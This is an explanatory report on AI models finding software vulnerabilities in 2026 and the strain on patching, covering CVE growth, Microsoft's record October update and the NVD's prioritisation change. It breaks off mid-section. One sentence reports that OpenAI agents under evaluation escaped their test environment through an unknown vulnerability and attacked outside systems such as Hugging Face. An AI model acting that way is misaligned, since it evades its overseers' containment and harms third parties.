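# AI-found software flaws and the capacity to fix them in October 2026

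## What was reported in October 2026 and how a flaw becomes a fix

A vulnerability is a software bug that lets an outsider break the software's security. In 2026, AI models began finding far more vulnerabilities than before, which raised the question of whether the people who fix software could keep up. On October 19, 2026, the newsletter AI Weekly headlined its edition 540 "AI is finding software flaws faster than teams can fix them."

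AI Weekly is a curated newsletter that summarizes stories from other outlets, so its headline is an interpretation of their reporting, not a count of flaws and fixes. The edition had three security items: Microsoft's October update with more than 1,400 fixes, an attack involving the Chrome browser, and a delay to the next release of the PostgreSQL database after a run of bug reports. It also carried items from company filings. Of the three security items, the PostgreSQL delay comes closest to what the headline claims. The Microsoft update is, on its face, evidence that one company can fix a great deal, and the browser attack may have little to do with a shortage of repair staff.

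The newsletter advised setting aside staff time to fix flaws before paying for a tool that will find more of them. Whether that is good advice depends on how much of the work comes after discovery and who has to do it.

### From discovery to installation

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists six phases from discovering a vulnerability to installing the fix on a running machine. Counting writing and testing the fix separately gives seven steps: discovery, report, triage, writing, testing, release and installation.

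The capacity to find flaws used to be scarcer than the capacity to fix them. In *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and McKinney (2026) describe the search for severe vulnerabilities as expensive work that took years of training.

The finder then reports the flaw to whoever looks after the code. That may be a company with a paid security team. In open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, it is a maintainer: a person responsible for the project, often an unpaid volunteer. The usual arrangement is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately and publishes only after a fix exists or an agreed time has run out. The agreed period of secrecy is the embargo. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company's own flaw-finding program, gives the convention as 90 days from discovery,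 or about 45 days after the patch if one arrives sooner. The point of the secrecy is to avoid creating a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before any patch exists. (Security researchers also use the word more loosely, for any flaw the maintainers did not know about.)

In *SoK*, a survey by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out that a 90-day embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. Few people could search for such flaws then, so the figure is a poor guide now that thousands can use the same model to search the same code. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

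The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real and deciding how urgent it is. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and their exploitation, says a maintainer is best placed to judge whether the flaw is a vulnerability or just a bug, whether anyone can reach the faulty component, whether somebody has already found the flaw, and whether it falls outside the project's security boundary. These questions are hard for someone who doesn't know the code. CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently, so the work can be repeated. To decide urgency, teams often start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

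A patch is the change that corrects the flaw. Stopping one particular crash can be easy, but a good patch must also remove the flaw completely, preserve the program's intended behavior and fit into a large codebase that keeps changing. For these reasons, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) calls repair the "dominant bottleneck". People get patches wrong too, and Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability fully. So somebody has to test the patch, and somebody who knows the project has to review it.

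Older versions of a program that are still in use need fixes too, but projects often decline to backport fixes, or copy them over from the newest version. In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), published by The Hacker News, the software company Chainguard reports that a large share of the flaws AI models find affect only old versions, because the models scan the software that organizations run. Often the project had fixed the newest version years earlier, but nobody had filed a public notice, so users of the old version had no warning. The project also had no place to put a fix for them.

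The patch becomes public on release, usually with an advisory and a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities. Each entry is also called a CVE. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and affected products to these entries. Some vendors release patches on a fixed schedule. The best known is Microsoft's Patch Tuesday, on the second Tuesday of each month. Publication also helps attackers, who can study a patch to learn what it corrects. Lbath and colleagues point to demonstrations in which models built working attacks from public fixes within hours.

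A patch protects users only once it is installed on their machines. Computer operators must first test the update on their own systems and schedule its installation. According to a study cited by Lbath and colleagues, a patch for client software in enterprises can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Fixes can be slow even when attackers are known to have exploited a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. According to Verizon, organizations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, where remediation means all the work from a confirmed flaw to a corrected system, including installation.

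### How language models find flaws, and what changed in 2026

Before language models, a common automated method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. A language model works more like a human reviewer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's setup in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to check, repeating this as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem.

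To use the method at scale, the researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. They then run separate copies of the model on different files, starting with the highest-rated, so that hundreds of copies do not all find the same bugs. Afterwards, another copy reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and important. Human specialists check the most severe findings before anyone contacts a maintainer.

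This method differs from asking a chatbot for its opinion of the code because it involves running the program. It works best for errors in how a program handles memory, because a standard tool can reliably detect those errors as they happen. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, every one was real. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because such errors are easy to verify. There is no reason to expect the same record for, say, mistakes in the rules about who may see which file, because no tool detects those as reliably.

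AI agents were finding software flaws before the surge. Google's Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software in 2024, and Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

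On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own software first. The model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, some in code that experts had reviewed for decades. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical.

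OpenAI's models showed similar abilities. In July, agents that the company was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI described the Defense Factory, a pipeline that writes and checks fixes for partner organizations. Only 0.53% of its fixes later had to be removed. By then, anyone could download GLM 5.3, a comparable Chinese model released in August. It built working attacks in 12% of Anthropic's trials, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

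AI can also write patches. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84%. Yet repair did not speed up along with discovery. A company can run a thousand copies of a model overnight, but the reports go to the few people who know the project, and maintainers are responsible for the code for years after it is patched. In its May update, Anthropic described the limit as "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". Some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

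Chainguard disagrees about which step causes the backlog. It says the problem is disclosing fixes responsibly, and was never writing them. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and its own figures of more than 40,000 findings and more than 2,000 patches leave some room to doubt that writing fixes isn't a problem, though many findings may not need a patch of their own.

Whether a flaw gets fixed seems to depend more on who owns the code than on who writes the patch. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in code they controlled. Outside maintainers were slower. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that 5,087 vulnerabilities had been disclosed to 680 open-source projects by November 2, and the company knew of 629 that had been patched. Lbath and colleagues find the same pattern across bug-finding programs.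 Maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, compared with 58 to 94% where finders selected their reports carefully. The comparison is loose because the programs differ in what they searched and how serious the flaws were. One of the low figures also comes from a Linux testing system that predates language models, so bulk reporting was already an ineffective way to get flaws fixed.

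### The remediation gap and the backlog

The remediation gap is the difference between how fast people and tools find flaws and how fast those flaws are remediated. The resulting backlog consists of reported flaws that nobody has yet checked or remediated. A team can have a large backlog but no gap if it now remediates flaws as fast as they are found.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose a team of eight people, each working 40 hours a week, receives 100 reports a week. Triage takes 2 hours per report, or 200 hours in total. If 25 of the reports are real and each takes 10 hours to fix, the fixes take another 250 hours. The team needs 450 hours a week but has only 320, so its backlog grows by 130 hours every week. After ten weeks, the backlog is 1,300 hours, about a month's work for the whole team. If the team triages everything first, it has 120 hours left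 each week, enough to fix 12 of the 25 confirmed flaws and leave 13 unfixed.

In general, with R reports a week, t hours of triage per report, a share p of real ones, f hours per fix and H hours of staff time, the backlog changes each week by

R × t + R × p × f − H.

The same invented team does better or worse as the terms change:

| Change to the example | Triage hours | Fixing hours | Total | Against 320 available |
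|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 250 | 450 | 130 short |
| A filter removes 50 of the 75 false reports | 100 | 250 | 350 | 30 short |
| A filter removes all 75 false reports | 50 | 250 | 300 | 20 to spare |
| Each fix takes 5 hours | 200 | 125 | 325 | 5 short |
| A filter removes 50 false reports and each fix takes 5 hours | 100 | 125 | 225 | 95 to spare |
| Twice as many reports of the same quality | 400 | 500 | 900 | 580 short |
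| 100 reports, of which 90 are real | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | 780 short |

A filter helps a good deal, assuming it takes up none of the team's time and never discards a real flaw, but it has to be nearly perfect to close the gap alone. Halving the time per fix almost closes it. A less accurate filter combined with a smaller cut in time per fix would be enough to close it.

The last row is the one that resembles 2026. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of the severe findings from Mythos Preview, and 90.6% proved valid. People tend to think of AI reports as junk that wastes maintainers' time, as many of them were. When most reports are valid, a filter can remove very few, so the team faces far more work than it did when three reports in four were wrong. The team is better off knowing about the flaws, but it can't fix them all.

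Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the cost of identifying suspected flaws from the costs of validating them, proving that they matter, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and shipped. A cheaper model directly reduces the first cost, but the others fall only if its reports come with better evidence. In the invented example, each real flaw takes the team 18 hours: 8 to triage the four reports it must read to find one, and 10 to fix it. If discovery became free, the team would still spend 18 hours per flaw. A report that came with a reliable way to reproduce the problem, a test and a patch worth reviewing would reduce that time. Pesoli and colleagues expect such reports to become more valuable as suspected flaws become cheap to find.

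The example's 10 hours per fix also exclude everything that happens on users' machines. Every organization that runs the software faces a similar calculation, with incoming updates in place of reports.

Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share with a CVSS score of 7 or more rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records list no tool, so AI's true share is unknown and probably higher.

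Repair times barely changed in a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This is some evidence against AI Weekly's headline, since these vendors have not slowed down. But the median covers only fixed flaws, so it leaves out reports that maintainers have not read, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it included only 28 fixed cases, so the increase could be the start of a trend or noise.

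## Microsoft's October update of more than 1,400 fixes

On October 13, 2026, Microsoft released patches for 1,413 vulnerabilities, more than it had ever fixed in one month. *Microsoft fixes 1,102 Windows vulnerabilities in record October 2026 update* (Huculak, 2026) lists 1,102 in Windows, 134 in Office, 61 in Microsoft's developer tools and 36 in SharePoint Server, a document-sharing product. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that at least 78 were critical, meaning an attacker could use them with little or no action by the victim.

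Attackers were already using one of the flaws, CVE-2026-96951, in the Windows Shell, the part of the system that displays the desktop and files. Windows normally marks files from the internet and warns people before opening them. A specially made file could get past that warning, although the victim still had to open it. CISA ordered federal agencies to install the patch by October 16, three days after its release, as Trent (2026) notes in *IT Pros Weekly Roundup*. Some flaws with no known attacks looked worse. One in Outlook, with a CVSS score of 9.8, let an attacker send an email that ran code on the recipient's computer as soon as Outlook showed a preview of the message.

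Other outlets published slightly different numbers. *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026) lists 1,411 flaws, 70 of them critical. It also counts three zero-days where Krebs on Security counts one, because Microsoft uses the label for flaws that became public before the patch, even if nobody has exploited them.

Larger differences come from what each count includes. Microsoft's *September 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 974 flaws in the company's own products and republishes another 25 in other organizations' software. Capstone Technologies Group's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 33 CVEs Including CVE-2026-58611* (2026) reports the combined total of 999. Some counts also include flaws in online services, which Microsoft fixes on its own servers without customers having to act. This is one reason Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security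 Update Review* (2026) lists 621 flaws for July while others list 570. Adding the roughly 480 browser flaws that Microsoft also listed that month would bring either total above 1,000.

These disagreements are small compared with the growth over the year. In late 2025 Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The March 2026 release fixed just 83, according to CyberScoop (2026). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026) reports 173 fixes for April and more than 137 for May. The number rose steeply in July. August's release was smaller but "still huge by historical standards", according to Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2026 Security Update Review* (2026).

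| 2026 release | Flaws fixed | Other published counts |
|---|---|---|
| June | 206 | 219 |
| July | 570 | 621 |
| August | Fewer than in July | |
| September | 974 | 973 and 999 |
| October | 1,413 | 1,411 |
| November | 1,093 | About 1,090 |

(The 219 for June is the company's own figure, from Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026).)

Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in all of 2020, the previous record year, when it fixed 1,261. By November 10, the total for 2026 was above 5,100, about four times the 2020 figure. Childs (2026) writes in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* that November also exceeded the total for every earlier year, but November's 1,093 fixes were fewer than the 1,261 in 2020.

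The number of critical flaws did not rise with the total. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) counts 113 in September, or 12% of that release. The share was about 6% in October and much the same in November. So October's record came from less severe flaws, which can still be useful to an attacker. In November, 535 of the flaws let someone with limited access to a machine gain more access.

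### How Microsoft uses AI to find and fix flaws

In April, Microsoft said its first large release of the year did "not reflect a significant increase in AI‑driven discoveries", according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. Microsoft credited an Anthropic researcher who had used Claude with finding one of the flaws.

A month later, Microsoft's account had changed. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), the company said that its own staff had found a greater share of the flaws than in earlier months, many of them with AI, and that outside researchers were using AI too. It told customers to expect larger releases "for some time". It also revealed a new scanning system codenamed MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness). MDASH found 16 of May's flaws, about 12% of the release.

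Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published in July, describes how the system works on Windows. MDASH scans the most important program files for suspected flaws. AI models from several families, including other companies' models, then debate whether each one is real. A second set of tools, built for Windows, tries to prove each flaw that passes this stage and discards the remaining false alarms. Engineers see only the findings that pass both stages. This kind of filter would help the invented team in the previous section, and Microsoft has the resources to run it.

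AI also helps engineers fix the flaws. It explains failures to them, proposes fixes that match the surrounding code, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in Windows. It also picks the tests most likely to show whether a change has broken something. Microsoft says it is building tools to write and check fixes from start to finish, with people still reviewing the code. It does not say how many of the released patches AI wrote. Krebs on Security assumes AI wrote many, which seems likely given how well current models write patches.

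Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the MDASH scanner found all 21 flaws that the company had planted in a test driver, with no false alarms. In two real Windows components, it found 96% and 100% of the flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years. These scores are good, but they cover only flaws that Microsoft already knew about. They don't measure what share of unknown flaws MDASH finds, which would help predict how many more releases of this size are coming.

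Microsoft credits language models for the high volume of fixes in October, and the timing fits, since the company fixed about 100 flaws a month before it began using these tools. But in May it also cited years of better automation and more outside researchers, and said that no single model or change was responsible. Microsoft also has an interest in crediting AI, because it is testing MDASH with customers. In July, it called the larger releases "evidence that defenders are getting better at identifying and addressing issues". That description is flattering, given how many of the flaws were in Microsoft's own software, but it is probably fair.

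### What the count leaves out

Microsoft has fixed the 1,413 flaws, so the October release is evidence that its capacity to repair software has grown along with its capacity to find flaws. From September to November it released an average of 1,160 fixes a month, more than eleven times its rate a year earlier. For the steps that Microsoft controls, this is evidence against AI Weekly's headline.

The comparison could mislead if Microsoft had started to fix and count minor flaws that it used to leave alone. In May, it said it had not changed its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix, but would keep reviewing them. Either looser criteria or more thorough scanning could explain the lower share of critical flaws in October. The fixes may also have become easier on average. Microsoft says AI is mostly finding well-understood kinds of flaw, and engineers have standard remedies for many of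 those.

The bigger gap in the evidence is the size of the backlog. Neither the May note nor the July article gives the number of confirmed flaws waiting for a fix, and even that number would be too low, since some of the suspected flaws that MDASH fails to prove are presumably real. The October release doesn't show whether the backlog grew or shrank. It shrank by 413 if Microsoft confirmed 1,000 new flaws that month, but grew by 587 if it confirmed 2,000. The drop in November is just as hard to interpret. Microsoft may be running out of flaws that its tools can find, or its engineers may have finished fewer fixes that month.

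Microsoft also owns the code, pays the engineers and sets the release date, so even if it is keeping up with the flaws being found, that is weak evidence that volunteer projects are keeping up too.

Releasing a patch is only part of fixing a flaw. The organizations that run Windows must do the rest, and probably few of them have increased their staff elevenfold.

### Cumulative updates

Muncaster writes that Microsoft released more security updates in October than in all of 2025, when it released just over 1,100. Both totals count flaws. There are far fewer packages to install, because most of Microsoft's patches arrive in cumulative updates, each containing all the fixes so far for one version of a product. A computer that missed September's package gets those fixes by installing October's.

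In September, according to its notes, Microsoft released fixes for 723 Windows flaws in 32 packages for different versions of Windows, and any one computer needed only one package. The fixes for all 974 flaws across its products came in about 120 packages. Office 2016, one exception to this bundling, still gets individual patches and had 18 that month.

Microsoft's October fixes also came bundled in packages. According to Microsoft's *October 13, 2026—KB5127648* (2026), a single package covered three versions of Windows 11. According to Nair's *October 2026 KB5127694* (2026), a second package fixed 20 flaws in the .NET Framework, a set of components that many Windows programs rely on. With one more for Office, an ordinary office PC needed about three packages. A company with 5,000 such PCs therefore had around 15,000 installations to carry out, mostly with automatic tools. The number would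 have been about the same if the three packages had fixed only 100 flaws.

Two other kinds of work do grow with the number of flaws, and one is reading about them. Many security teams look up every CVE to see whether it affects their systems. At ten minutes each, 1,413 entries would take 235 hours, or almost six weeks of one person's time, and the next release came out four weeks later. In October Microsoft began sorting flaws into "risk cohorts", so that a team can answer a question once for a whole group, such as which of its machines open untrusted files. Microsoft calls the groups "exploratory" and says they don't replace the assessment of individual CVEs, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026).

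The other is dealing with breakage. Every fix changes some code, and any change can disrupt a program that depended on the old behavior. Suppose each fix has a small chance q of breaking something that a particular company uses, and that the fixes are independent of one another. The chance that a package with n fixes breaks at least one thing is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing trouble, a package of 100 fixes has about a 1% chance of causing trouble, and a package of 1,102 has about a 10% chance. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and no single version of Windows needs all 1,102 fixes, so the real increase is smaller. But a package with ten times as many changes deserves more testing, even though it takes no longer to install.

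Bundling also means that if one fix in the Windows package stops a company's payroll program from working, the company can't skip that fix and install the others. It has to accept the fault, delay the whole package, or find a workaround. Microsoft offers a partial remedy called Known Issue Rollback, which lets customers reverse one troublesome change and keep the rest of the update, but only after someone has identified which change caused the problem.

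### Why testing is still slow

In July, Microsoft advised installing security updates as soon as possible, but acknowledged that many organizations need to test them first. Microsoft tests the updates itself and has a program in which selected customers try them before release, but it can't test every combination of hardware, settings and in-house software that its customers use.

Some updates deliberately change or remove features that existing systems rely on. According to a trade column reposted on longform.social, Microsoft made two such changes in April. One changed the default encryption in Kerberos, the system that checks people's identities when they sign in to a Windows network. Old equipment that supports only the earlier method might no longer be able to sign in, and Microsoft rated the change as high-risk. The other turned off a feature for installing Windows across a network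 without anyone present. Checking that a computer still starts would catch neither problem. Someone has to know which equipment, such as an old warehouse scanner, still uses the earlier sign-in method.

Other breakage is accidental. In May, a fault from an earlier month could still send some Windows 10 and Windows Server machines into BitLocker recovery, according to another column on longform.social (2026). BitLocker encrypts a computer's disk, and a machine in recovery won't start until someone types in a long key. A thousand laptops in recovery at once would keep a help desk busy for days. Microsoft's September notes list 14 packages with known issues, including those for Windows Server 2022 and 2025.

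To limit the damage, companies usually install an update in stages, starting with test machines, then a small group of employees, then gradually everyone else. Each stage has to last long enough for people to use their programs normally, and some programs run only at the end of the month. Servers may have to wait for a night or weekend when they can restart. More staff would speed up the checking but wouldn't shorten most of the waiting.

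About two weeks before each security release, Microsoft publishes an optional preview of the new features and other improvements it will include. Testing the preview catches some problems early. But the preview leaves out the new security fixes, which are the part of the release that has grown, so customers first see those on Patch Tuesday. Microsoft's Autopatch service can install updates in stages and contain a problem before it spreads. Hotpatching applies some updates without a restart, which removes one cause of delay. Neither checks whether a company's programs, such as payroll, still produce correct results after an update.

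Organizations also have to patch other companies' products. On the same day in October, Adobe released fixes for 174 flaws in 11 products. Microsoft warned in its May note that it might need to issue urgent updates outside the monthly schedule more often, which would interrupt tests already under way.

### How long installation takes

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*, an annual review of attacks and defenses, came out around October 1. According to Trent's summary of the report, the median time from discovery of a vulnerability "in the wild" to a working attack is well under 24 hours, while organizations often take 30 to 60 days to fix vulnerabilities. If both figures are right, attackers have about a month or more to use a new attack on many networks.

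The comparison needs care, though. In a November post about its device-management tools, Microsoft (2026) cites the same report for a weaker claim, that attackers *can* weaponize new vulnerabilities in under a day. That may be true of only the fastest cases, whereas a median describes the typical one. The median also seems to cover only the small minority of flaws that interested attackers, because it is measured from discovery in the wild. Trent doesn't specify in the summary which organizations or flaws the 30 to 60 days cover, or how many machines need the patch before remediation counts as complete.

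That last point can change the answer greatly. Lbath and colleagues cite a figure of more than six months to reach 90% of machines. This is compatible with 30 to 60 days if most machines get the patch fairly soon and a minority wait much longer. Laptops that are rarely turned on and servers that companies are afraid to restart would produce that pattern. Verizon's 26% figure for known exploited vulnerabilities measures whether patching was completed, not how long it took. Companies should be installing those patches first, so the figure for ordinary flaws is probably no better.

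All of these measurements predate the October release. The Verizon figure is for 2025, when Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month, and the *Digital Defense Report* appeared two weeks before the October update. The measurements show that installation was already slow, but not whether the larger releases have made it slower. Security specialists do say the volume is putting extra strain on corporate teams.

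One piece of evidence on that strain from October is a survey by Socura, a British security company, in which 22% of UK chief information security officers said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday. Muncaster reports the result as a sign that the workload is having an impact. Socura has a commercial interest in the subject, and the survey measures how people feel about the work rather than how late the patches are. The result would be more informative alongside answers to the same question from 2025.

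Delays in installing patches may also be getting more dangerous. Childs notes that attackers had used only one of November's flaws before its patch came out, and says this makes sense because AI is better at working backward from a patch than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret. If so, more of the danger comes after Patch Tuesday, when attackers can study the patch and many customers haven't installed it. This is one expert's judgment, and a single month with one exploited flaw isn't enough to test it.

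Most patching delays will never matter, because attackers use very few of the flaws. Only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities had entered the KEV catalog in 2026 by the October release, and Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) also find in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attacks concentrate on a small subset. But companies can't install only those few patches on Windows and delay the rest, because the fix for the exploited Shell flaw came in the same package as hundreds of others. They can choose which machines and products to update first.

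## How databases and security teams ranked the backlog

Companies rank the flaws in their software to decide what to update first, and in 2026 they had far more to rank. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* gives 48,175 new CVEs for 2025, and Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives 48,185. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecast a median of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By June, FIRST expected about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

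That was still much too low. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. Even at 13,000 new CVEs a month, the year will end at about the top of FIRST's February range.

Most of the acceleration came in the summer. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). The timing helps to distinguish growth in newly found flaws from bookkeeping, which accounted for much of the growth in the spring. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that GitHub, which hosts open-source projects, published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. Many were new numbers for old advisories. VulnCheck's CVE count rose from 26 to 837.

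These two organizations' combined increase of 4,339 accounts for about two thirds of the total's 46% excess over forecast, although Gamblin says they explain it "almost entirely." The forecast he used, 43,757 for the year, is well below FIRST's published median. Measured against that median, the spring total was only slightly high.

October's CVE count was more than twice the 5,784 that the revised model expected. Renumbering old advisories is unlikely to explain so large a miss. Gamblin's statement in May that "this is not a vulnerability explosion" was reasonable at the time but now seems outdated. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching now drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

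### The claim about 3% of all critical bugs

On November 2, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted a comment that the past month had brought "3% of ‘critical’ software security bugs, in all of recorded history". That percentage roughly matches the counts in Quintin (2026), *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation post about October's PHP flaws. Quintin counts 13,000 new CVEs in October and about 400,000 since 1988, which works out to 3.25%.

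The total of 400,000 is consistent with Gamblin's data, which include 329,934 CVEs as of May 1. Adding those published from then until October 25 gives about 396,000.

Both numbers include CVEs of every severity, so the word "critical" is wrong, since CVSS reserves it for scores of 9 or more. *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (anoni.net, 2026) points out that Quintin's post calls all of them critical security bugs. Trend Micro finds that the critical share has roughly halved as the total has grown, so those 13,000 entries probably contained less than 3% of all critical flaws. Not all of these flaws were found in October, either, because a CVE's date shows only when the entry was published.

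The figure of 13,000 is too low in one respect, because Quintin's post came out on October 23 and can cover only about three weeks. At the same pace, the full month would have brought about 17,500.

### The NVD's change of April 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, uses the word enrichment for adding severity scores and product lists to CVE entries. Scanning tools compare the product lists with the software on a company's machines to show which flaws are present.

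On April 15, NIST (2026) announced that the NVD would stop trying to enrich every entry and would enrich only the riskiest. Submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NVD staff enriched almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

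This decision came before the summer's surge, which has made the shortage much worse. At the 2025 rate of about 3,500 a month, the staff could enrich only about a quarter of 13,000 new entries.

NIST still gives full treatment to flaws listed in the KEV catalog and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order defines as critical, such as operating systems and web browsers. It labels other new entries "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog from before March 1 into a "Not Scheduled" category. That backlog contained no KEV flaws, because NIST had always handled those first.

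Users can still read a low-priority entry, along with any details the submitter supplied. But the entry may lack a product list, and without one a scanner can fail to report that a company has the flaw. It may also lack a severity score if the submitter didn't give one. Users can email NIST to request enrichment, but they have to know about the flaw first. The change is probably hardest on people with unusual software, such as a dental practice whose records program no federal agency uses.

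NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has provided one. The submitter is often the company that made the software, so a second opinion has some value. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026) compares VulnCheck's ratings with NIST's for 40 entries, and they agree on 84% of the individual answers. In one case, VulnCheck judged that an attacker needed no privileges on the machine, and NIST changed this to low privileges. For an otherwise severe flaw, that change lowers the score from 8.4 to 7.8, and an error of that size matters less than a missing product list.

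### Five ways to rank a flaw

**CVSS** measures how bad a successful attack could be. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and whether the victim has to do anything, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The basic score doesn't include the likelihood of an attack. So many flaws now score high that it doesn't narrow the list much. If 56% score 7 or more, as Lbath and colleagues found for July to October, 13,000 new entries include about 7,300 that look urgent. Ignoring the rest isn't safe either, as Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* warns that attackers can combine medium-severity flaws into a serious attack.

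**The KEV catalog**, CISA's list of exploited flaws, is much shorter. CISA had added 324 flaws in 2026 by November 27, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), or about one a day. The catalog is incomplete, so a flaw's absence from it doesn't mean the flaw is safe. VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for the year by mid-November, more than four times as many. CISA adds a flaw only if users can do something about it, which may explain part of the difference.

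FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (**EPSS**) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on past attacks, and FIRST updates the scores daily. The model has little data on new flaws. Its estimates also cover attacks anywhere in the world, so attackers may not try to exploit a high-scoring flaw at a particular company.

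Low scores can also add up. Suppose a company has 2,000 unpatched flaws, each with a 0.5% chance of being attacked somewhere within a month. None would pass a 10% cutoff, yet the expected number attacked that month is about 2,000 × 0.005 = 10.

**SSVC**, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision tree. A team answers a few questions about a flaw, and each path through the tree ends in an action, such as fixing it at once or waiting for the next routine update. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of June 10 to civilian federal agencies, uses a similar approach to set patching deadlines. It has four questions:

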